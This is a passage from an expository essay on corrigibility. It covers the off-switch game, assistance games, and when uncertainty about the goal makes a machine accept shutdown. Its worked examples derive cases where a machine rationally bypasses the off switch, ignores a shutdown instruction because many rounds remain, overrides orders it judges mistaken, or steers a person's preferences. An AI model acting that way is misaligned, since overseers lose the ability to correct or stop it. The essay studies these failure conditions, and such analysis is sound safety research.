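The knowledge comes from the mentor instead. The mentor doesn't need to define harm or recognise every dangerous action. It only needs to know one safe action in each situation, as Ebtekar and Cohen note about their own mentors. This requires much less than the specification that Bengio and colleagues take as given. But all the bounds are relative to the mentor. If a doctor gives drug B to everyone, a machine that copies the doctor exactly adds no risk by this measure, but 20 of every 100 patients still die of an allergic reaction. Plaut and colleagues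 say that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

The measure of similarity also contains some of that knowledge. Suppose the danger jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then close in size but call for different treatment, so the assumption fails. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place the two far apart. It would, but a description that separates cases by how dangerous they are already contains a good deal of knowledge about harm. They require the machine only to judge distances correctly, not to have the description itself. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

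Mythos 5 seemed to mistake a real person for part of an exercise. A machine that made the same mistake when comparing a situation with ones it already knew would treat the situation as familiar and would not ask for guidance.

#### When there is nobody to ask

Giving every deployed machine a mentor would be expensive, and some machines have to act before help can arrive. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a machine that can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always worth 0, while acting is worth at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The machine knows only that acting is good in the most familiar situation and that the value of acting changes gradually as situations differ more from that one.

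They first show that the machine must be cautious from the start. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a machine that always acts in the first round, as standard learning algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone.

They also show that caution has a limit. Suppose all 1,000 rounds take place so far from anything familiar that acting might be worth 1 every time or −999 every time, with equal probability. A machine that tries acting once loses 999 if the answer is bad. A machine that never tries misses out on 1,000 if the answer is good. Either way, it loses about 500 on average compared with the best choice. No algorithm can guarantee a loss that becomes small relative to the number of rounds, and the only way to rule out disaster is to abstain every time.

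Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does learn. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the machine has more rounds ahead of it. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round goes to zero, but the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

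A machine that acts cautiously without a definition of harm still relies on one assumption about harm, that abstaining is safe. This may well be true for a program that recommends investments, but it isn't for a machine halfway through an operation.

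## Why uncertainty about the goal can make a machine accept shutdown

The cautious machines described so far stop or ask for help because their designers built in a rule requiring it. Designers can instead give a machine a goal that it serves better by letting people stop it.

Most goals give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve them once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine needs only a goal and some ability to plan to resist shutdown, not a survival instinct.

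Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed a way round this in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Their machine aims at whatever is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. A human who reaches for the off switch therefore gives the machine evidence that its plan is bad.

### The off-switch game

In this one-round game, the machine moves first. It is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

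| Machine's move | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Defer: propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Human and machine receive the same payoff. This makes the game an assistance game, a model in which the two share one utility function that only the human knows. (Older papers use the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.)

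Let π(U) be the chance that the human allows an action worth U. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two moves, is

gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs.

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. To see what follows, split the machine's beliefs into two parts. Let G be the chance that the action is good times its average value when it is good, and let L be the chance that it is bad times the average size of the loss when it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L, because the machine takes the bad cases along with the good ones. Deferring is worth G, because the human blocks the bad cases. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so

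gain = min(G, L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, so deferring is never the worse choice. The paper's main theorem is that deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, because both G and L are then above zero.

In Russell's example, a personal assistant, Rob, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers to Alice, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds a hotel that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like. The table also includes one that she would probably dislike.

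| Hotel | Range of values | Book at once | Defer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Likely | −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Unpromising | −60 to 40 | −10 | 8 | 8 |

For the unpromising hotel, Rob's best alternative to deferring is to switch off, which is worth 0. Rob still does better by proposing the booking to Alice, because she might want it. So the theorem also gives the machine a reason not to shut itself down whenever it has doubts.

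Rob defers even about the likely hotel, but he gains only half a point by doing so. The incentive to defer can become very small as the machine grows more confident. If Rob's belief is a bell curve centred on 10, the gain is about 4 when the standard deviation is 20, 0.8 when it is 10, and 0.04 when it is 5.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

If Rob cannot reach Alice, it books the doubtful hotel, just as it would if it were certain that the hotel was worth 10. More generally, a machine that cannot learn more about its goal can replace its whole spread of beliefs with the average and behave in the same way. Uncertainty changes what Rob does only because Rob might learn something from Alice's answer.

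Rob learns nothing from a switch that trips at random. If a faulty switch stops half of all bookings regardless of their value, leaving it connected makes the doubtful hotel worth 5 instead of 10, so Rob does better by bypassing the switch. If a booking is worth −10 on average, Rob does better by switching itself off than by leaving the decision to the faulty switch.

We can separate the two effects. When the action looks good on average, the gain equals the covariance between π(U) and U minus the chance of a shutdown times E[U]. The covariance measures how much the human's approval rises with the action's value. For the doubtful hotel, a switch that tripped at random 40% of the time would lower Rob's expected score by 4 points. Alice also says no 40% of the time, but she does so in the bad cases, which adds 12 points and makes the net gain 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version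 of this split for bell-curve beliefs.

#### A machine that is certain

If Rob knows U, or thinks it does, there is nothing to average over. The gain is then π(U) × U − max(U, 0), which works out as

- −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is zero or more
- U × π(U) if U is negative

Neither expression is ever positive. (The paper prints them with the two conditions swapped, which would give a certain machine a reason to defer even to somebody who pressed the switch at random.)

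Suppose Rob is certain that a hotel is worth 10, and Alice approves 95% of such bookings. Deferring to her loses half a point on average, so Rob books without asking. If Alice never makes a mistake, deferring gains nothing and loses nothing, so Rob has no reason to prefer either move. Certainty about the goal therefore gives the machine no reason to accept or resist shutdown, but even slight doubt about the human's judgment then gives it a reason to resist.

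#### The price of extra uncertainty

Making a machine too uncertain about its goal can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a designer who sells robots to customers with different tastes. Each robot receives a noisy reading of its customer's taste, and the designer can make it more deferential by having it treat the reading as noisier than it is. The robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that level increased their incentive to defer but made them less valuable to their customers, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

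Extra uncertainty can leave Alice worse off even if she has the last word, because she can veto only what Rob proposes. Suppose one hotel is worth 30 to her and another −30, and Rob has a hint that correctly identifies the good one 90% of the time. If Rob uses the hint, it proposes the good hotel nine times in ten, so deferring is worth 27 to Alice, and Rob's gain from deferring is 3. If Rob ignores the hint, that gain rises to 15, but deferring is then worth only 15 to her, because half the time Rob proposes the bad hotel, she refuses, and she gets nothing.

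If only one of five hotels is good, ignoring the hint is an even worse trade-off. The gain rises only from 3 to 6, while the value to Alice falls from 27 to 6.

#### Other beliefs and other humans

The original analysis of human error assumed bell-curve beliefs and a particular pattern of mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs and treat a fallible human as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. This lets them describe the machine's decision with five numbers: the chance p that the action is good, its average value when it is good (e⁺) and when it is bad (e⁻), and the chances r⁺ and r⁻ that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

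p × r⁺ × e⁺ + (1 − p) × (1 − r⁻) × e⁻

(Their proof contains a term for the human's mistakes in the bad cases, as here, but the printed theorem has r⁻ in its place.) If Alice is always right, this gives 0.6 × 30 = 18 for the doubtful hotel, as before.

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose Alice's only mistake is to refuse the doubtful hotel when it is worth less than 6 to her, which happens in one good case out of ten. The formula puts the value of deferring at 16.2, but the true value is 17.8, because the bookings she wrongly refuses are worth little to her. For people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, the five numbers make deferring look less valuable than it is.

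### Whether the machine values learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967:

Σ P(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

Here e runs over the possible answers to a question, and each maximum is over the available actions f. The left side is the value of hearing the answer and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is at least as large because the machine could plan to take the action that looks best now whatever the answer is. That plan is worth exactly as much as taking the action now, and changing it where an answer favours another action can only improve it.

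The theorem assumes that learning is free and doesn't change the options or the utility function. It also assumes that the machine maximises average utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real machines would satisfy all these assumptions. For example, Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and Rob might even have an incentive to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Neth sets that problem aside and concentrates on how the machine makes decisions.

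#### Risk aversion

Designers might want a machine to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. One theory that allows this, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, calculates an action's value by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the function is the square of that chance. The machine estimates that an action is 90% likely to be worth 10 and 10% likely to be worth −10, and that a human's answer would be right 85% of the time.

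- Acting now is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.
- Asking first is worth −10 + 0.985² × 10 + 0.765² × 10 = 5.6.

After a "no", the machine would still think the action 61% likely to be good, but would stop because it would find the risk too great. It foresees this at the start and prefers not to be stopped this way, so it acts without asking. A machine that maximised average utility would go ahead even after a "no", so hearing the answer would not leave it worse off.

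#### Imprecise probabilities

A machine may lack the evidence to settle on one probability, and some designers would have it use a range instead. Suppose an action is 60% likely to be worth 10 and otherwise worth −10, so that acting now is worth 2 on average. The machine can ask Alice first, but her "yes" and "no" might be swapped on the way, and the machine can't tell how likely that is. After either reply, the probability that the action is good could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the machine judges by the worst probability in the range, it will stop whatever the reply and get 0, so it prefers to act without asking.

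#### Doubt about its own updating

Neth cites a proof that exact updating is at least as hard to compute as the travelling salesman problem, and further results suggest that approximating it is also hard. A machine is also a physical object that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced one would presumably know this. Neth shows elsewhere that if a machine assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly, it should sometimes refuse free information.

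#### How much this matters for the switch

These are valid objections to relying on Good's theorem, but they don't defeat the off-switch theorem in its original setting. If Alice is rational, deferring gives Rob U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever U is, deferring is at least as good as either booking or switching off. A machine that maximises its worst-case payoff will therefore defer for the same reason as one that maximises the average, and so will a machine that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A machine's doubt about its own updating doesn't matter either if the switch works without the machine interpreting anything.

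In both numerical examples above, the problem was that the answer might be wrong. When that is possible, the difference between learning and deferring also matters. Neth points out that a machine that only learns Alice's answer can still choose either action. A machine that defers gives up the option of booking after a "no". That option is worthless if Alice is rational, but it may have value if she isn't.

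Neth's more general complaint, which is harder to answer, is that we can prove a machine will defer if we make strong assumptions about how it decides, but real machines may not satisfy them. With weaker assumptions that cover most machines, we can prove very little.

### More than one round

A machine that shuts down in a one-round game gives up only the action it was considering, but in a longer game it also gives up everything it could have done later. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine how much of the theorem still holds in longer games. In their version, the human can only tell the machine to shut itself down, not switch it off directly.

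Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two actions. Action a is worth −1 each time and action b is worth 1. In the first round, the machine proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, it would comply. But it has learned only that a is bad, and 99 rounds remain. If it does nothing for the rest of this round and proposes b in the next, it could still gain 99. Even if it gave b only a 10% chance of being good, staying on would be worth 9.9 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. It therefore ignores the instruction, although the human is rational, the machine is uncertain, and they share the same goal.

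Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". A rational human who knows that *b* is good will reply "wait" when the machine proposes *a*. The machine can then infer from an instruction to shut down that nothing it could still propose is worth doing, so it has nothing to gain by staying on.

This works in the model, but only if the human knows the value of everything the machine might propose in the remaining rounds. People often switch a machine off because something looks wrong and they want time to find out what, without having decided that the machine has nothing useful left to offer. If the machine realises this, it can no longer conclude from the instruction that staying on would be useless, and the 99 remaining rounds again give it a reason to stay on.

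Longer games also make proposals harder to judge. The machine may ask the human to approve a whole plan, with branches for different replies, and people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human could approve only plans in which the machine checks back before each small step. This would make the human's judgements more reliable, but the number of questions would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

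### When asking has a cost

Every question takes some of the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless.

Suppose asking Alice a question subtracts 1 from the value of deferring. Rob should still ask about the doubtful hotel, because deferring is worth 17 and booking at once is worth 10. For the likely hotel, deferring is worth 39.5 and booking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking. If every range is 100 wide, as in these examples, asking is worthwhile only when the chance that Alice would refuse is above 14%. Just below 14%, Rob doesn't ask, and Alice gets a hotel she didn't want about one time in seven.

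The burden of each question gives Rob a reason to act without asking, but not to disable the switch. The original game treats acting without asking and preventing anyone from intervening as a single move, but Rob can book the likely hotel and leave Alice free to cancel. If she cancels without being asked, Rob still learns something from her decision. Freedman and Gleave likewise note that a machine that skips some questions may still shut down when told to. They suggest treating corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, as a matter of degree. But leaving the switch connected is of little use if Alice finds out too late or the action can't be undone.

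Language-model assistants can already make this kind of calculation. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

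On a set of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also scored about six points higher than one that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the method often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

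The experiments used another language model in place of real users and measured how well the assistant asked questions. In the model of conversation behind them, the user can correct the assistant or end the exchange, and the assistant can't prevent either. The results support the claim that a machine can weigh the value of asking a question, but they don't show how it would respond to an off switch.

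### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with ten or fewer possible goals, because the machine has to plan while keeping track of everything the human might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a building game based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. They both gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one. When the assistant was trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of many variants built only 7% of the house.

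AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches possible sequences of moves and averages the reward over its predictions about the goal. The table compares it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. Both worked with a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
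|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses on their own, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitator 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own.

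The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest itself. It treated the human's intervention as evidence about the goal, which is the inference the off-switch game depends on. It had far more possible goals to consider than Rob does, and nobody had programmed it to respond to that correction.

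But the experiment did not test shutdown. The assistant could wait, move, place a block or break one, but there was no off-switch for the human to press or the assistant to disable. A misplaced block was also easy to remove. The paper comes closest to the problem in discussing an unsuccessful variant that was rewarded only for the assistant's own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the human from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

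More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well any machine could play such games over many rounds when the human's preferences can change from one round to the next. The human acts first, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference behind it. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. The pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining shortfall after a million rounds is about 3%, or 0.1% if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

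They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than a 63% share, unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. This makes the off-switch theorem harder to extend to large games, because the theorem assumes that the machine finds the best move. Finding that move takes a line of arithmetic in the one-round game, but in a large game the machine may have to settle for an approximation, and a machine that plays approximately well could still make the wrong decision about the switch. The 63% guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method, which people may not do, and the game it applies to has no off-switch.

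*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) doesn't have one either. It uses "corrigible" to mean that the human can steer the robot towards any goal, and gives an example of a machine that is uncertain about the goal and watches the human closely, but cannot be corrected in time.

Two stacked blocks stand on a table, and the human and the robot will each add one more. The human wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the human wants one at the side and one on top. The human places a block at the side. That is the only correct first move for the true design, but it is also one of two correct first moves for the wrong design, so the robot's belief in the true design rises only from 20% to 33%. The robot then wrongly puts the last block on top. If the human had started with a block on top, the robot would have been even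 more confident of the wrong design. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong design, no move by the human can prevent the mistake.

A second robot starts with the same beliefs and sees the same move. It differs only in assuming that the human chooses moves in order to be understood. On that assumption, someone who wanted a block on top would have put one there, because a block at the side could have misled the robot. The robot therefore takes the block at the side as a clear signal and finishes the right design.

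## What a human's intervention tells the machine

The two block-building robots saw the same move but drew different conclusions because they made different assumptions about how the human chose it. Similarly, when somebody presses an off switch, the machine observes only the press. To conclude that its plan was bad, it also needs a model of when people press switches.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of lightning, which can also turn a machine off but, like the faulty switch, provides no evidence about the plan.

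### Updating on a press, or on silence

Bayes' rule determines how far a press should change the machine's mind:

odds that the plan is good after a press = odds before × P(press | good) / P(press | bad)

Suppose Rob proposes the doubtful hotel, which could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. Rob starts with odds of 3 to 2 that she would like it. If Alice never makes a mistake, she never refuses a good hotel, so if she presses, the odds fall to zero. If she gets one decision in five wrong, regardless of the stakes, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 and the odds fall to 3 to 8, a 27% chance that the hotel is good. If she presses at random, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 2.

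Rob can update on Alice's silence in the same way, using the chances that she stays silent. The table includes an Alice who never makes a mistake but looks at only half of Rob's proposals, and Rob goes ahead with the rest.

| How Alice decides | Chance the hotel is good if she presses | Chance it is good if she doesn't | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 0% | 100% | 18 |
| Carefully, but looks at half the proposals | 0% | 75% | 14 |
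| Gets one decision in five wrong | 27% | 86% | 12.8 |
| Presses at random 40% of the time | 60% | 60% | 6 |

Booking at once is worth 10, so Rob should defer to every Alice except the random one.

A press from the inattentive Alice is as conclusive as one from the careful Alice, but her silence is much weaker evidence. If she looked at only one proposal in 100, her silence would raise the chance that the hotel is good from 60% to 60.2%. A machine that works faster than anyone can watch will therefore become confident for no good reason if it counts every missing objection as approval.

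### Reasons for pressing the switch

In the off-switch game, the human can object to only one action, so a rational human who presses the switch must be objecting to that action. Real people also have other reasons for pressing it. Suppose Alice has cancelled 12 of Rob's bookings, and Rob later found out why.

| Why Alice cancelled | Times | What Rob should do next |
|---|---|---|
| She disliked the hotel | 6 | Look for a different hotel |
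| She no longer wanted the trip | 3 | Stop booking and cancel the flights |
| She misread the price | 2 | Point out the real price and ask again |
| She needed the computer for something else | 1 | Carry on later |

If Alice cancels again without giving a reason, Rob's best guess is that she dislikes the hotel, but on this record that guess is wrong half the time. Rob should stop in all four cases, but what it should learn about Alice's goal differs among them. If Rob always concluded that the hotel was bad, a single cancellation over a misread price would lead it to steer her away from hotels she would have enjoyed.

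According to *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a blog post about research by Anthropic, people interrupted the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to provide missing technical context in 32% of cases, because it seemed stuck or slow in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. None of these reasons implies that the person thought the agent was doing harm, and in the 7% the agent had done its job.

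Alice could make the reasons easier to tell apart if she had more than one button. The "wait" reply helped in longer games because it distinguished an objection to one action from a judgment that nothing the machine could do was worth doing.

### A human who makes noisy mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human whose mistakes depend on what is at stake. This "noisily rational" human allows an action worth U with probability

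π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. If β is close to zero, she is almost always right. If β is very large, she might as well toss a coin. In between, she is more reliable about important decisions than about trivial ones.

Suppose the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off, is then

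gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

- σ² is the variance of the machine's belief, a measure of its goal uncertainty.
- π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the machine's beliefs, and it is zero for a human who presses at random.
- |μ| is the size of the mean, which is how much the machine prefers its own best guess to the alternative.
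- Pr(correction) is the chance that the human overrules this guess, either by stopping an action that looks good on average or by allowing one that looks bad.

This is the earlier split again, the benefit of informed corrections minus the cost of random ones.

For example, suppose Rob's belief about a hotel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, and Alice's β is 5. The gain is 6.57 − 3.24 = 3.33. The table shows how the gain changes as her decisions become noisier.

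| β | Chance that Alice refuses a hotel worth 10 | Rob's gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 38% | 0 |
| 100 | 48% | −3.8 |

With this kind of human, the gain is positive exactly when σ² is greater than 2β|μ|. In the table, σ² is 400 and |μ| is 10, so Rob defers as long as β is below 20. Deferring can help even when Alice makes many mistakes, because most of them are about hotels that hardly matter to her.

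#### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do. Its driving might be faulty, but the toddler could hardly recognise the problem or respond sensibly, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. This argument rests on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

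Suppose the car's belief about the value of the ride has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the toddler's β is 100. The gain from deferring is 4 × 0.0025 − 10 × 0.475, or about −4.7, so the car does better by bypassing the switch.

This result depends on the car's confidence as well as on the passenger's competence. Suppose the passenger is an adult with a β of 1, who would stop a ride worth 10 only once in about 22,000 times. 2β|μ| is now 20, but σ² is only 4, so bypassing the switch still gives the car a higher expected score. The car puts the chance of a bad ride at about one in 3.5 million, so by its estimate almost every press would be a mistake, even though presses are very rare. Leaving the switch connected would lower its expected score by only about 0.002, but a machine that simply maximises that score will still bypass the switch. If the car is overconfident about its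 driving, the adult then has no way to correct it.

### Misleading answers

Alice's answer can mislead Rob even if she has judged the hotel correctly. Neth suggests that she might be lying, answering strategically, or speaking over a noisy line on which "yes" sometimes sounds like "no". She might also be deceiving herself about what she wants.

Suppose the answer is misleading with probability ε, however much is at stake. For the likely hotel, which is worth between −10 and 90, deferring is worth

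0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once the error rate ε passes about 1.2%. For the doubtful hotel, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so Rob keeps deferring until ε passes about 31%.

The general limit is min(G, L) / (G + L), where G is the chance that the action is good times its average value when good, and L is the chance that it is bad times the average loss when bad. As Rob becomes more confident, the limit approaches zero, so with enough confidence he would stop deferring at any error rate above zero. If Rob were 95% sure that Alice would like a hotel, with a range of values still 100 wide, the limit would be 0.28%.

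Suppose the error rate is 2%, and Rob asks about the likely hotel and hears "no". Rob is now 84% sure that Alice doesn't want it. Booking it is still worth 2.8 on average, because she would gain 45 if she liked it and lose only 5 on average if she didn't. Rob would therefore rather book at once, which is worth 40 on average, than promise to obey her answer, which is worth 39.7.

Here too, the result depends on errors being equally likely whatever the stakes. Suppose Alice still gets 2% of decisions wrong, but only the closest calls, so that she refuses good hotels worth less than 1.8 and accepts bad ones worth more than −0.2. Deferring is then worth 40.48, and Rob defers. Rob therefore needs to know both how often Alice is wrong and whether her errors come from hesitating over close calls or from something like a bad telephone line.

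Neth doubts that designers could simply build Rob to assume that Alice's answers are always accurate. This may not be feasible, depending on how they train the machine. A machine that could not represent the possibility that people might mislead it would also be at a serious disadvantage in many tasks, such as playing the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and often lie.

Neth argues that deferring in almost every case may not be enough for a machine, because a single exception could do permanent damage and we have no good reason to think exceptions would be extremely rare. In one of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would accept this and doubts that their answer would be reliable, it may go ahead without asking.

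### Whether to ignore a mistaken human

A machine may be right to ignore a person who is probably mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a self-driving car should comply when its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a human orders an action in each round, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human's preferences never change, and the robot learns about them from the orders. The researchers measure the robot's obedience, which is how often it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", which is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following every order.

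Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse, on average, than one that obeys blindly, and that it always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. With enough experience, this robot follows an order only when the order is the best one the human could have given.

To see how disobedience can help, suppose Alice prefers coffee to tea but orders the wrong drink one morning in five. An obedient robot brings her the right drink 80% of the time. Another robot has recorded eight orders for coffee and two for tea so far. If she orders tea today, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that she prefers coffee, so the robot brings coffee. It will soon be right almost every morning.

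Alice may also have ordered tea because she felt like it, but a robot that assumes her preferences are fixed has to treat an unusual order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues remark that a coffee robot that didn't listen to orders would be hard to sell.

They also ran simulations in which a noisily rational human chose among ten actions. The more irrational the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgement. But the robot also took longer to reach that gain, because a less rational human's orders are less informative.

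How obedient a robot is at the start depends on how it learns. One method uses no prior and picks the preferences that make the human's orders so far most likely. A robot using this method will follow its first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. A robot with a prior may refuse. The robot without a prior also acts the same way if it misjudges how noisy the human's orders are, which isn't true of the theoretically optimal robot.

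When the robot's model left out something the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot would have done. Including irrelevant features made it more obedient. As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had a robot obey the first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain each one on its own. If the model often failed to do so, the robot concluded that the model was missing something and kept obeying. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then.

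#### The prior comes back

Neth accepts that Rob can act rationally, given its beliefs, when it doesn't defer. The problem is that whether Rob defers depends on those beliefs once Alice's answers can mislead it. Suppose they are misleading 2% of the time. Rob defers if it starts with the beliefs about the doubtful hotel, because deferring is worth 17.5 and booking at once is worth 10, but it books without asking if it starts with the beliefs about the likely hotel. If Alice's answers were always accurate, it would defer in both cases.

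Much of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, because the human could always correct the machine. If the human is imperfect, designers have to write down a reasonable prior over preferences instead, and Neth sees no reason to expect this to be easier.

The theorem about the autonomy advantage doesn't refute this objection because the advantage is an average over the preferences that the robot's prior allows, weighted by that prior. If the prior is wrong, the average is over the wrong cases. This happens in the simulations with missing features, which support Neth.

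### Telling preferences from mistakes

Rob can judge that Alice is mistaken only if it knows what she wants, but it is trying to work that out from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't establish both what someone wants and when they are mistaken.

They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and blunders. Even if Rob could predict exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still fit her behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from it.

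For example, suppose Alice cancels every expensive hotel and keeps every cheap one.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What Rob should book |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap hotels | Competently | Cheap hotels |
| Expensive hotels | Always takes the worse option | Expensive hotels |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit | Any hotel |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | Competently | Any hotel, as long as it asks her |

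Watching Alice for longer could not tell these four apart, since they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. The choice between them matters a great deal because, whatever Rob does, there is some reward function for which the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few more characters, so an Alice who wants expensive hotels and always chooses wrongly is about as simple as one who wants cheap hotels and chooses well.

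Explanations of a person's behavior that nobody would accept, such as pure habit, may even be simpler than the true one, because a realistic explanation has to describe many biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to cover why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is more complicated but don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

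Yet people often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption in the off-switch game is that Alice tends to allow what is good for her and stop what is bad, which rules out the Alice who always chooses wrongly. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a machine from treating a press as evidence. But somebody has to supply the assumption that connects presses with preferences, because the machine can't learn from behaviour alone how far to trust the switch.

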